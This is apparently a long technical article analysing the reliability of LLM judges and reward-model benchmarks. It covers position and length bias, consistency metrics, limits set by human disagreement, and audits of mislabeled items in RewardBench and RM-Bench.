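Reasoning did help when there was something to work out. On the base-10 additions it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 63.9% to 84.3%.

### Why combining both orders made GPT-4 steadier but no more accurate

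In this method, GPT-4 reasons about the pair in both orders. If the two verdicts conflict, it uses both explanations to make a final decision. Agreement on the adversarial pairs rose to 96.0%, but accuracy was 80.1%, below the 80.8% of the plain prompt with rules.

The method starts from the reasoning-first prompt, so that prompt is the fairer baseline. With it, GPT-4 was right in both orders on 70.4% of pairs, wrong in both on 17.2%, and inconsistent on 12.4%. After the extra step, it was right in both on 78.1%, wrong in both on 17.9%, and inconsistent on 4.0%. The extra step resolved most of the conflicts correctly, but it didn't fix the pairs where GPT-4 had preferred the wrong answer in both orders, because they had no conflict to resolve.

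Combining both answer orders made ChatGPT much more consistent but only slightly more accurate. Compared with the plain prompt with rules, it raised agreement between the two orders from 61.3% to 80.1%, but accuracy only from 30.6% to 33.3%. The share of pairs ChatGPT got wrong in both orders grew from 50% to 57%.

### Perhaps the judge never noticed the error

An alternative explanation is that weak models can't detect that the polished answer doesn't follow the instruction. If so, the order of the criteria doesn't matter.

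The contrast between GPT-4 and ChatGPT gives this view some support. The rules that raised GPT-4's adversarial accuracy from 73.1% to 80.8% slightly lowered ChatGPT's, from 32.0% to 30.6%. Even with its own criteria and a reference answer, ChatGPT reached only 38.9%. In the illustration, a judge that doesn't detect the difference in adherence behaves as if Δa were zero. Because w_a multiplies Δa, such a judge scores 32% at any value of w_a when Δs is −0.75.

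But a judge that only failed to notice the error would score near 50%, as ChatGPT did when it compared two sums and chose by position. For a judge to score 32%, something must also pull it towards the wrong answer. The two explanations therefore work best together. ChatGPT mostly misses the error and goes by general quality, while GPT-4 often sees the error but doesn't always give it enough weight.

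Two things confound this contrast. The filter kept pairs that ChatGPT-based judges had got wrong, which lowers all of ChatGPT's scores. A weak model may also detect an error but fail to apply the rules, and the results would look the same as if it had missed the error. Other models fell in between, with LLaMA-2 and PaLM 2 each gaining about 4.5 points from the rules.

GPT-4 also did badly on base-9 additions. It scored 21.3% with the rules, presumably because the wrong answer looked like the familiar base-10 sum, and 22.2% when it reasoned first. When it also wrote its own criteria and reference answer, it scored 93.5%. As with the price of Benjamin's books, GPT-4 could evidently do the sum, but not reliably when shown a wrong total. A rule about priorities could not have fixed this, because GPT-4 was misjudging which answer was correct.

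All of these are 2023 models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current judge would choose the wrong answer in the same pairs. The choice of remedy, which a later section covers, still depends on whether a judge misses an error or notices it but gives it too little weight.

### Criteria that change from pair to pair

So far, we have assumed that a judge gives each criterion a fixed weight. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, from December 2025, argues that these weights often change with the answers being compared. Its test, SAGE, needs no human labels because it measures only whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with each other.

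SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each. That makes 15 pairs per question, and the judge compares each pair in both orders, using the MT-Bench text with the tie option. Two measures summarise the 30 verdicts:

- **Intra-pair instability (IPI)** is the share of the 15 pairs on which the judge's verdict changes when the answers swap places.
- **Weak total order violation (TOV)** is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

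Lower is better for both measures. In the easy set, the six answers come from models ranging from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to the tiny Llama 3.2 1B. In the hard set, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are much closer in quality. The table shows six of the 13 judges.

| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, easy | TOV, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.09 | 4.08 |
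| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.087 | 0.269 | 1.33 | 4.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.115 | 0.396 | 1.76 | 6.36 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.164 | 0.502 | 2.50 | 7.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.41 | 8.87 |

Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, changed its verdict on a quarter of the hard pairs when the two answers were swapped. Most of these judges were roughly three times as inconsistent on the hard set as on the easy one.

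TOV partly depends on IPI. A pair with conflicting verdicts always needs at least one change, so TOV can't be lower than 15 times IPI. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that minimum accounts for 1.08 of the 1.09 TOV on the easy set and 3.75 of the 4.08 on the hard set. Nearly all of the inconsistency therefore comes from swapping the order of the answers, and contradictions across pairs, such as cycles, add little.

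The researchers attribute inconsistency on close pairs to situational preference, meaning that the judge applies different criteria to different answers to the same question. The inconsistency alone doesn't prove this, because a judge with fixed criteria and a little noise would also waver when the answers are almost equally good. To test their explanation, they had a judge write a rubric (a list of criteria) once for each question and then use it for all 15 pairs of answers to that question. IPI fell by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%.

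These reductions are relative, so a judge with an IPI of 0.40 would drop to about 0.34, and most of the inconsistency would remain. Fixing the criteria also may not be what helped, since writing any rubric makes a judge think about the question first. Writing a fresh rubric for every pair would have been a fairer control. Shifting criteria probably explain part of the instability, but the evidence doesn't support the paper's description of situational preferences as "extreme".

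The researchers also tried other wordings of the judging prompt on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and the scores barely moved. But these wordings still listed qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and detail without ranking them, so they also left open which quality should matter most. The result therefore doesn't show that the prompt is unimportant.

Reasoning had a better effect here than in the 2023 experiment. When the researchers told judges to give only a verdict, most became less consistent on the easy set, and Llama 3.1 8B's IPI rose by 65%. Results on the hard set were mixed. Qwen3-30B became much less consistent without an explanation, while DeepSeek-V3's IPI fell by 25%. These figures don't contradict the 2023 result, because SAGE measures consistency rather than accuracy, and a judge that always chose the longer answer would get a perfect score.

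In practice the two tend to go together. Across the 13 judges, IPI on the easy set had a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean identical rankings) with error rates on the adversarial pairs of Zeng and colleagues. This could be because stronger models are likely to do better on both.

### When the right answer is the shorter one

Length is the easiest surface feature to measure. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) compares several judges on public tests, including RewardBench and its successor, and shows how much length still affects a small judge. On the paired tests, always choosing the longer answer would have scored between 42% and 47%, so the right answer was more often the shorter one.

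When prompted to give a verdict without reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose the longer answer on 55.9% of all pairs and on 34.2% of pairs where the shorter answer was correct. These figures imply that it was right on about 66% of pairs when the shorter answer was correct and on somewhat more than 80% when the longer one was. The two groups of pairs probably differ in more than length, but one would expect this gap from a judge that gives some weight to length itself.

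A trained reward model of about the same size, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, chose the longer answer on only 8.2% of the pairs where the shorter one was right. With suitable training, an 8-billion-parameter model can therefore detect most of these errors. This weakens the claim that small judges fail simply because they are small.

Removing a bias helps only if the judge has a better basis for choosing. The study's main subject, CLM, is a model that chooses an answer by comparing numerical representations of the texts. It was almost unaffected by length, and it changed its verdict in only 0.02% of cases when the order of the answers changed. But it was nearly useless as a judge, with 54.9% accuracy on RewardBench. When the right answer was shorter, it chose the longer one 45.3% of the time, which is close to guessing.

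A sharper test would change the answers' surface features but not their substance. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes how to build answer pairs for this test by rewriting them to remove a surface feature from the better answer and add it to the worse one. In the illustration's terms, this lowers Δs and leaves Δa roughly unchanged.

More detailed instructions may also keep judges from favouring longer answers. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), six judges given a detailed rubric scored answers with factual errors much lower and did not consistently favour longer answers. However, they graded one answer at a time, so they never had to choose between a plain correct answer and a polished wrong one.

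## Close pairs: hidden differences and real disagreement

On an adversarial pair, anyone who checks both answers against the instruction can usually tell which is better. Close pairs are harder to interpret. People may disagree about a close pair because some of them missed a mistake, because the answers are equally good, or because they want different things from an answer. The votes can look the same in all three cases, but the correct verdict differs.

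### Three reasons for a split vote

Suppose a user is discussing a research paper with an assistant and asks it at the start to leave out the statistics. Five replies later, the assistant includes some, in a reply that reads well and is accurate. A second conversation about the same paper is otherwise just as good, but the assistant follows the instruction throughout. The second conversation is better, and most people who missed the slip would probably agree once someone pointed it out. A judge could in principle get every pair of this kind right.

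Suppose the user asks for a colour of the rainbow, and the two answers are "red" and "blue". The correct verdict is a tie. If the prompt doesn't allow ties, the judge has to pick one, but it should not consistently prefer either answer. A judge that always picked "red" would pass a position-swap test and still be wrong.

In other pairs, people see the same differences between the answers but disagree about which is better. In an example from Cao and colleagues, someone asks whether to buy a stand mixer with a tilting head or one with a bowl that lifts. Answer A recommends the bowl lift because it is sturdier. Answer B recommends the tilting head and tells a funny story about getting buttercream on one's wrist. All seven people who rated the pair found A more concise and B more vivid, yet three preferred A, three preferred B and one had no preference. The 21 LLM judges split ten to eleven.

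Nobody seems to have missed anything in this case. If the judge stands in for one particular user, the correct verdict is the answer that user would choose. If it stands in for users in general, the most accurate verdict is that about half would prefer each answer, which a single letter can't express.

When raters have to pick a winner, votes can land near 50:50 either because the answers are equally good or because raters' tastes are evenly split. A tie option helps to distinguish these cases, because raters with no preference can choose it and those with firm preferences won't. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't distinguish them, since it gives the two answers equal scores in both cases.

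*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines why annotators disagree through a manual analysis of 100 contested pairs from each of two datasets. Common causes were answer length, format and personal taste. People also disagreed about refusals, including which of two refusals was better. Earlier work had found that annotators favour longer answers on average, but individuals often differed about how much detail they wanted.

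People can disagree about a pair even when the better answer depends on a fact missing from the prompt rather than on taste. In another case from Cao and colleagues, a user writes "Remind me in 30 minutes to pick up milk". One answer gives instructions for setting an alarm, and the other promises to give the reminder. Three people preferred the first and four the second. If the assistant can't set reminders, the promise is false and the user may forget the milk. If it can, the first answer is needlessly unhelpful.

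### How far disagreement limits a judge

Suppose a share p of people prefers answer A, and the label records the choice of one person picked at random. If a judge chooses A with probability q, it matches the label with probability

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

This is linear in q, so a judge does best by always choosing the more popular answer, and no judge can match individual labels more often than max(p, 1 − p). Two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², the chance that both choose A plus the chance that both choose B.

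If 70% of people prefer answer A, a judge can agree with them at most 70% of the time, by always choosing A. Two people picked at random agree only 58% of the time. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another by siding with the majority. This could explain why GPT-4 agreed with experts on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. GPT-4 would not need better judgement than the experts to do this.

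A single vote can also differ from what most people prefer. In one pair that Cao and colleagues collected from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on anonymous answers, someone asks whether 1 + 1 is 11. The original voter preferred a serious correction to a playful answer. Of the seven people who rated the pair later, four preferred the playful answer, one preferred the correction and two chose neither. A judge scored against the original vote would be marked wrong for agreeing with the majority.

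The formula can also be used to estimate p from the agreement rate. The 66% human agreement mentioned earlier, from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), compares one person with the majority vote of three others. The majority chooses A with probability 3p² − 2p³, which makes it more reliable than one person when p is above one half. If all pairs are alike, 66% agreement therefore implies a p of about 0.74, compared with about 0.78 if the same rate came from comparing two individuals. With p at 0.74, the limit is 74% for matching one person's label and 83% for matching the majority vote of three.

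But real pairs differ in how much people agree on them. At the other extreme, everyone might agree on 32% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. Agreement would still be 66%, but no judge could expect to match more than 66% of labels, even if each label were a majority vote. One of the GPT-4 prompts tested in *AlpacaFarm* matched the majority vote 68% of the time. Depending on the mix of pairs, that could be about as good as possible or 15 points below the limit.

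More generally, if two people agree on a share a of pairs, the limit for matching one person's label lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. The often-quoted 63% agreement on MT-Bench doesn't fit this formula because it includes ties. Without ties, Zheng and colleagues found 81% agreement for the first turn of each conversation and 82% for the second. An agreement of 81% puts the limit between 81% and 89%, and GPT-4's 85% was already in that range in 2023.

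MT-Bench seems to contain a mix of clear and doubtful pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% when the two models that wrote the answers were evenly matched to nearly 100% when one was much stronger.

Some of the disagreement was also tentative. When an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the expert GPT-4's judgment. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some had presumably missed a flaw, while others may have had only a weak preference or deferred to a fluent explanation.

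### Questions with a known answer

*JudgeBench* avoids disagreements over taste by using questions whose answers a program can check. It also proposes that judges consider first whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is factually and logically correct, and only then whether people would like its style.

The paper illustrates this with a question about the capital of Spain. The answer "1+1=2" is true, but it ranks below "Barcelona", which is wrong but addresses the question. "Madrid" would rank above both. Style matters only when both answers follow the instruction and are correct.

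This order is stricter than the weighted sum in the previous section, where enough polish could make up for an error. It gives judges the ranking of criteria that the generic prompt lacks. But a strict order works badly when some faults are more serious than others. Taken literally, it would rank a correct answer that is one word over the length limit below a false answer of the right length. Its last step also doesn't specify whose taste in style should count.

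To build the test, the researchers had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times each. They kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on academic knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. Since GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, they are similar in style, and a judge that prefers polished writing has little basis for choosing between them.

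Finding the error was about as hard as solving the problem. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and picked the right answer in 56.6% of the pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and picked the right answer in 64.3%. GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at doing it, but the reverse was true for programming.

Each judge compared every pair in both orders and got no credit for a pair if its two verdicts contradicted each other. A judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs, and one that always chose by position would score zero. GPT-4o's 50.9% with a plain prompt was therefore well above chance, although the paper treats 50% as the score for random guessing and describes GPT-4o's result as no better than that. The best judge in the paper, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its highest effort setting, scored 80.9%.

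### The same 21 judges on both kinds of test

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, collecting about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs. All the judges used the same comparison template, with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. To measure agreement, they took one verdict per pair on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons, 350 JudgeBench pairs and 2,981 RewardBench pairs. In separate runs, they repeated comparisons and swapped the order of the answers.

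The table shows eight of the judges. The MT-Bench accuracy leaves out comparisons that people called a tie.

| Judge | JudgeBench accuracy | MT-Bench accuracy | MT-Bench kappa | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4 | 84.9 | 0.511 | 95.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6 | 84.8 | 0.489 | 94.3 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 85.4 | 83.3 | 0.441 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | 83.6 | 0.457 | 94.0 |
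| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.6 | 78.8 | 0.376 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7 | 83.2 | 0.451 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 84.1 | 0.465 | 89.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5 | 81.0 | 0.406 | 82.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B are 30 points apart on JudgeBench but less than one point apart on MT-Bench. Across all 21 judges, kappa ranges from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench and only from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench.

Disagreement among people probably explains most of the bunching in judges' scores on MT-Bench. If the experts agree 63% of the time with ties counted, and chance agreement is 33%, their kappa is about 0.45. That is in the middle of the judges' range, so the judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. The best tie-free accuracy, 85.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also within the estimated limit of 81% to 89%. The labels leave so little room above Llama's score that MT-Bench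 can't show how much better a judge like Gemini is.

The age of the answers may add to the effect. They came from six models from 2023, ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many pairs are easy for any modern judge. The experts disagreed on many of the remaining pairs.

Swapping the order of the answers gives further evidence that the two tests are hard for different reasons. The median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts a little more than half as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench. A likely reason is that these judges can find the error in a JudgeBench pair, whereas some MT-Bench pairs have no error to find.

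The 2026 JudgeBench scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Norman and colleagues counted single verdicts. GPT-4o mini scored 50.0% under the original rule and 67.6% in their study. It changed its verdict on 38% of pairs when the answers swapped places. A single run gets about half of those pairs right, which would add 19 points to the original 50.0% and bring the score to 69%. The change of rule can therefore explain the whole increase.

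Strong judges have still improved a great deal. Some of the scores may be too low because Norman and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning in the seven models that have it, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. That would probably matter most on JudgeBench.

RewardBench separates the judges less than JudgeBench does. Nine of the 21 scored between 93% and 96% overall.

### One flawed reply in a conversation

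JudgeBench pairs have little to do with everyday chat. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for hidden flaws in longer conversations about research papers, biomedical texts and company reports. One conversation in each pair contains exactly one flawed reply. In that reply, the assistant may contradict itself, evade the question, bury the main point, invent an answer, forget an earlier instruction, fail to ask what an ambiguous question means, or refuse a question it could have answered.

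GPT-5.5 writes the two conversations separately from the same documents. If it copied one conversation and changed a single reply, a judge could find the flaw by comparing the two. The better conversation must include the same kind of challenge as the flawed one. For example, if the flaw is an invented answer, the user in the better conversation also asks something the documents don't answer, and the assistant admits that it doesn't know. The flawed reply must match the others in tone and length.

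GPT-5.5 then checks each pair, this time knowing where the flaw should be. It checks that the flaw is in the intended reply and that there are no others, and compares every other factual claim with the document. Of 1,200 candidate pairs, 821 passed.

The researchers removed another 118 pairs on which every judge was right or every judge was wrong, since these don't help to rank judges. They inspected 120 of the remaining 703 by hand and found 17 that were mislabeled or ambiguous, mostly among the hardest pairs. They dropped those 17 and the hardest 5% of the rest, which left 652.

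A judge gets credit only if it correctly names the better conversation, the flawed reply and the type of flaw. In a pair of six-reply conversations, a random guess would succeed once in 84 tries, compared with once in two for an ordinary pairwise verdict. A judge that finds the flaw but misnames it gets no credit, but this hardly affects the ranking. When Tang and colleagues ignored the type of flaw, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the old one.

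They then rated judges and pairs on one scale, using the Bradley-Terry model as if each judgment were a match between a judge and a pair. On this scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a judge's odds of being right by ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1,959 points, followed by GPT-5.5 with 1,867. GPT-oss 20B came last of the 21 judges, with 762. On any given pair, Gemini's estimated odds of being right were 1.7 times those of GPT-5.5 and about 1,000 times those of GPT-oss 20B.

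Weak judges often gave the same diagnosis whatever the flaw was. One judge chose evasion 42 percentage points more often than it occurred, the largest such gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose each type of flaw at a rate within two points of its true share.

GPT-5.5 may have placed second partly because it wrote the pairs. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. *JudgeBench* reports the opposite effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on pairs of answers by GPT-4o but only 44.8% on pairs of its own answers.

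The difference may come from how the errors arose. The wrong answers in JudgeBench are real mistakes, and a model that made a mistake while solving a problem may well repeat it while judging. In RankJudge, the model plants a flaw on purpose, so it may be better at spotting the kind of flaw it would write itself.

Tang and colleagues also tried four new prompts for Opus 4.7, including one with decision rules and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. None brought it up to the level of the older Opus 4.6. They conclude that prompting can't close a gap in capability, but that is a lot to infer from one model. They explain the result by saying that Opus 4.7 decides for itself how long to think and often stops too early. If so, it may be reasoning too little rather than lacking the capability.

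Some planted flaws would not bother every reader. Forgetting an instruction is plainly a fault, but *Diverging Preferences* lists how an answer is organised among the things people disagree about. A RankJudge label reliably shows which conversation was meant to be worse, but some users might still prefer that conversation if its flaw is something like poor organisation.

### When a judge sees the differences but weighs them differently

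A judge may notice everything that matters to people and still choose a different answer than they do. Cao and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by keeping a judge's comparisons on the 87 attributes described in the previous section and changing only how much each attribute counts. They fitted the weights to the labels in each of 17 datasets instead of to the judge's own choices, using three quarters of the labeled pairs for fitting and the rest for testing.

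Average agreement with the labels across all 21 judges and 17 datasets rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. The table shows selected results for Kimi-K3, which had the highest average agreement before reweighting. MT-Human contains the expert votes from MT-Bench, and SHP contains preferences between answers on Reddit.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Human | Human preferences | 72.8 | 81.2 |
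| SHP | Human preferences | 59.6 | 68.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | Human preferences | 64.0 | 66.9 |
| RewardBench | Benchmark | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| IF-RewardBench | Benchmark | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| JudgeBench | Benchmark | 93.5 | 80.5 |

New weights can't add information that was missing from the attribute comparisons. The gains on MT-Human and SHP therefore suggest that Kimi-K3 had seen differences that mattered to the annotators but had weighed them differently. People show the same pattern. On 21 contested pairs, the seven human raters agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but on only 57.6% of overall choices. (The researchers selected these pairs because LLM judges disagreed about them, so the figures don't describe ordinary pairs.)

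But the weights may not explain all of Kimi's gain. Its original verdict came from a single comparison, while the reweighted one combines comparisons on 87 attributes, each made in both orders. Combining so many comparisons can remove noise even if the judge was already weighting the attributes correctly.

The study also counted a verdict as an error if a program couldn't read it, which may have lowered some starting scores. On MT-Human, Qwen3.5-122B started at 50.6%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-27B started at 73.6%. After reweighting, they scored 79.9% and 78.3%. The larger model is unlikely to have started out judging no better than chance. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on their own sample of MT-Bench without reweighting, and the scores ranged from 78.8% to 85.1%.

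Reweighting can also raise accuracy through a shortcut. In the part of RM-Bench that Cao and colleagues used, the right answer is always plain and the wrong one always elaborate. Average accuracy there rose from 65.1% to 94.4%, but a formula could achieve that by favoring plain answers, without getting better at identifying correct ones.

On JudgeBench, Kimi's own verdicts were much more accurate than the weighted sum. JudgeBench's labels depend on whether the solution is right, which Kimi could usually determine. Adding up its judgments of dozens of other qualities, with weights fitted to only 463 pairs, lowered accuracy. Reweighting is therefore useful for matching a judge to a particular group's tastes, but it can make verdicts less accurate when one answer is objectively wrong and the judge can already identify it.

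### Treating equal answers as equal

Most tests have a designated winner for every pair, so they can't penalise a judge for preferring one of two equally good answers. Zheng and colleagues found that judges correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical. They also took 23 answers containing a numbered list and put a reworded copy of the list before the original, adding no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

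RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has a part called Ties with 102 questions that have many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Each question comes with several right and wrong answers, which the judge or reward model scores separately. Every right answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones.

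Suppose one judge gives "red" 8.0, "blue" 7.8 and the wrong answer "brown" 3.0. A second judge gives them 9.0, 5.0 and 4.5. Both rank "brown" last, so both would score 100% in a pairwise test of right against wrong answers. But the second judge puts four points between two equally good answers and only half a point between "blue" and "brown", so it meets the first condition and fails the second.

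## How much of the gap is a faulty answer key

If many of Chat Hard's labels were wrong, part of the chat-hard gap would come from the test itself.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched seven tests, including both versions of RewardBench, for faulty labels. They collected verdicts from 114 models, dating from 2023 to 2026, on almost 21,000 items. On a correctly labeled item, stronger models should choose the official answer more often than weaker ones. If they choose it less often, the official answer may be wrong.

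### Finding suspect labels

Item response theory comes from the statistics of exams. It gives each question a curve that shows how likely a test taker of a given ability is to get it right. In this audit the test takers are models, and the curve gives the probability that a model picks the official answer:

P(match) = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is the logistic function again, and θ is the model's ability, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Four numbers describe the item:

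- a, the discrimination, is how sharply the curve changes with ability.
- b, the difficulty, is the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends.
- c, the floor, is the chance that a very weak model matches the official answer. Guessing between two answers gives 0.5, but c can be lower if the other answer is tempting.
- d, the ceiling, is the chance that an extremely strong model matches the official answer.

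For an item with a = 2, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, a model one standard deviation below average in ability matches the official answer 56% of the time, and a model one standard deviation above average matches it 94% of the time. If d is 0 instead, the figures are 44% and 6%, so the more able model matches the official answer less often.

Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability, leaving out items whose results conflicted with the overall ranking of the models. They then fitted every item's curve twice, first with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the item if the second curve fitted better. They excluded items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, and a few with no clear majority.

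Among the 200 items with the strongest audit signal, 95% were mislabeled, excluding items where both answers were defensible. A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten best models rejected the label, did almost as well, at 91.5%. The audit therefore mostly finds labels that the best models reject.

### A flagged pair about 3D printing

In one flagged Chat Hard pair, the user asks why their 3D prints keep coming loose from the printing surface before they are finished, and how to prevent it. The chosen answer attributes the problem to a surface that is not smooth enough, an incompatible material and a poor temperature setting. It then recommends a smooth surface, a compatible material and a better temperature. The rejected answer explains that prints can warp and gives five practical steps, such as putting glue on the surface, heating it more and levelling it.

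The curve with a ceiling of 0 fitted this pair much better than the curve with a ceiling of 1, making the models' actual verdicts about 35% more probable per model (as a geometric mean). Land and Bikel read the pair themselves and agreed with the stronger models.

This is a Neighbor pair, so the rejected answer originally answered a similar question, probably one about warping. The labelling rule for these pairs counts an answer to a different question as worse. The rule failed here because the same advice solves both problems, and the researchers missed the mistake when they checked by hand.

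A different rule, labeling the answer GPT-4 rated higher as the better one, failed in a flagged MT-Bench Hard pair about business etiquette in Japan. The chosen answer lists 13 points, one of which is that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings. Land and Bikel call this a reversal of the actual norm. The rejected answer is shorter and has no such error. GPT-4 evidently missed the mistake or gave it little weight.

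*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) argues that these GPT-4 labels also favour reward models trained on GPT-4's own preferences. But this bias can't affect the Chat Hard score much, because MT-Bench Hard makes up only 8% of the section.

### How many labels are suspect

The audit fitted curves to 412 Chat Hard pairs and flagged 41 of them (10%). Land and Bikel read the 29 with the strongest signal. These included 8 of the 45 MT-Bench Hard pairs in their copy of the test (18%) and between 4% and 7% of the pairs in each LLMBar subset. The LLMBar rates are close to the 5% of adversarial pairs on which Zeng and colleagues' two annotators disagreed.

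The labels in Chat, the easy section, were no more reliable. The audit flagged 26 of its 196 fitted pairs, or 13%. Most Chat labels simply mark the answer from the stronger of two models as better, though that model sometimes gives the worse answer. In one flagged pair, the user asks the assistant to play a climber on the summit of Everest and describe the view and the emotions. The chosen answer begins by explaining that an AI has no emotions, while the rejected one plays the part.

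Some flagged items have two defensible answers rather than a wrong label. In one Chat Hard pair, the responses are creative slogans for an environmental organisation, and both are reasonable. Across all the tests, 81% of flagged items were either mislabeled or had two defensible answers, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

### What faulty labels do to the scores

If all 41 flagged labels are wrong, a perfect judge would match the other 402 of the 443 Chat Hard pairs in the audit's copy and score 91%. Some flags may be false alarms, and the audit may have missed some errors. If 81% of the flagged labels and 3% of the rest are wrong, about 45 pairs are mislabeled and a perfect judge would score about 90%. Above about 90%, a higher Chat Hard score is not clear evidence of a better judge.

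The same calculation gives 91% for Chat, where 254 of 280 pairs would have correct labels. If a judge treated suspect labels the same way in both sections, those labels would lower both scores about equally and leave the gap unchanged.

But a judge might treat the flagged labels on Chat and Chat Hard differently. Llama 3 70B scored 97.6% on Chat in 2024, which is more than a perfect judge could get if all the flagged labels were wrong. It disagreed with the answer key on only about nine of the 358 pairs, so it must have agreed with most of the flagged labels. In the worst case, all the flagged labels are wrong, and it agreed with every one on Chat and rejected every one on Chat Hard. Its true accuracy would then be 88% on Chat and 68% on Chat Hard, and its gap would shrink from 39 points to 20. On the same assumptions, GPT-4 Turbo's gap of 20 points would almost disappear.

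This worst case is unlikely because the audit's selection method ensures that weaker models match flagged labels more often than stronger ones do, in both Chat and Chat Hard. The judges of 2024 are fairly weak by the standards of 2026, so they probably matched some of the suspect Chat Hard labels too. Faulty labels lower the scores of the best judges the most and explain little of why a weaker judge scored 59%.

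The results by subset support the same conclusion. The reward model Starling-RM-34B did far better on MT-Bench Hard, which has the highest rate of suspect labels, than on the Neighbor pairs, where the rate is much lower. Faulty labels may account for a few points of the smaller gaps, but they can't explain why the model did better on the subset with the higher rate of suspect labels.

### When the correct answer is too short

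Suspect labels matter much more in one part of RM-Bench, a test designed to separate substance from style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly says, in one sentence, that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. The second replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it wrong, and the third adds a clause to the wrong version. One reward model gave them scores of 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66, so the error lowered the score by only 0.01, and the longest answer scored highest despite being wrong.

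For the chat part of the test, the researchers had GPT-4o answer factual questions and then write versions of its answers with errors added. People checked that the original answer was correct and that the altered one contained the error. GPT-4o also rewrote both answers in other styles, so each exists as a short summary, detailed plain text and detailed formatted text. Each of the three correct versions can be paired with each of the three flawed ones, which gives nine pairs per question.

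RM-Bench sorts these pairs into three groups by which answer has the more elaborate style. The same facts are at issue in all three, but the audit flagged a very different share of the pairs in each.

| Chat pairs in RM-Bench | More elaborate answer | Flagged by the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The correct one | 43 of 292 (15%) |
| Normal | Neither | 44 of 326 (13%) |
| Hard | The flawed one | 112 of 349 (32%) |

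Since the added errors don't change between groups, the jump to 32% must come from the pairing of styles. Strong models might still be biased towards elaborate answers, but many of the short answers really are worse. The short answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 489 for the flawed, formatted answers. One user asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The short "correct" answer restates the task in one sentence and contains no code, while the rejected answer contains a working program. Another user asks for a recipe, and the "correct" answer describes the dish in one sentence, while the rejected answer lists ingredients, quantities and steps.

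The people who checked the answers verified the facts, but that doesn't establish which answer would serve the user better. A summary can be accurate and still leave out what the user asked for. *HelpSteer3-Preference* recommends RM-Bench as a test that avoids RewardBench's biases, but RM-Bench's hard chat pairs have a larger share of suspect labels than any part of RewardBench. If all 112 flagged labels were wrong, a perfect judge would score only 69% on these pairs.

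RM-Bench still gives good evidence of style bias, because its mathematics and programming labels are more reliable. They depend on known answers and on tests that run the code, and the audit flagged only 3% of the hard mathematics pairs and 12% of the hard programming pairs. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best reward model in the original study, scored 28.4% and 30.7% on these two sets, which is too far below chance for faulty labels to explain.

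### A human check that found almost no errors

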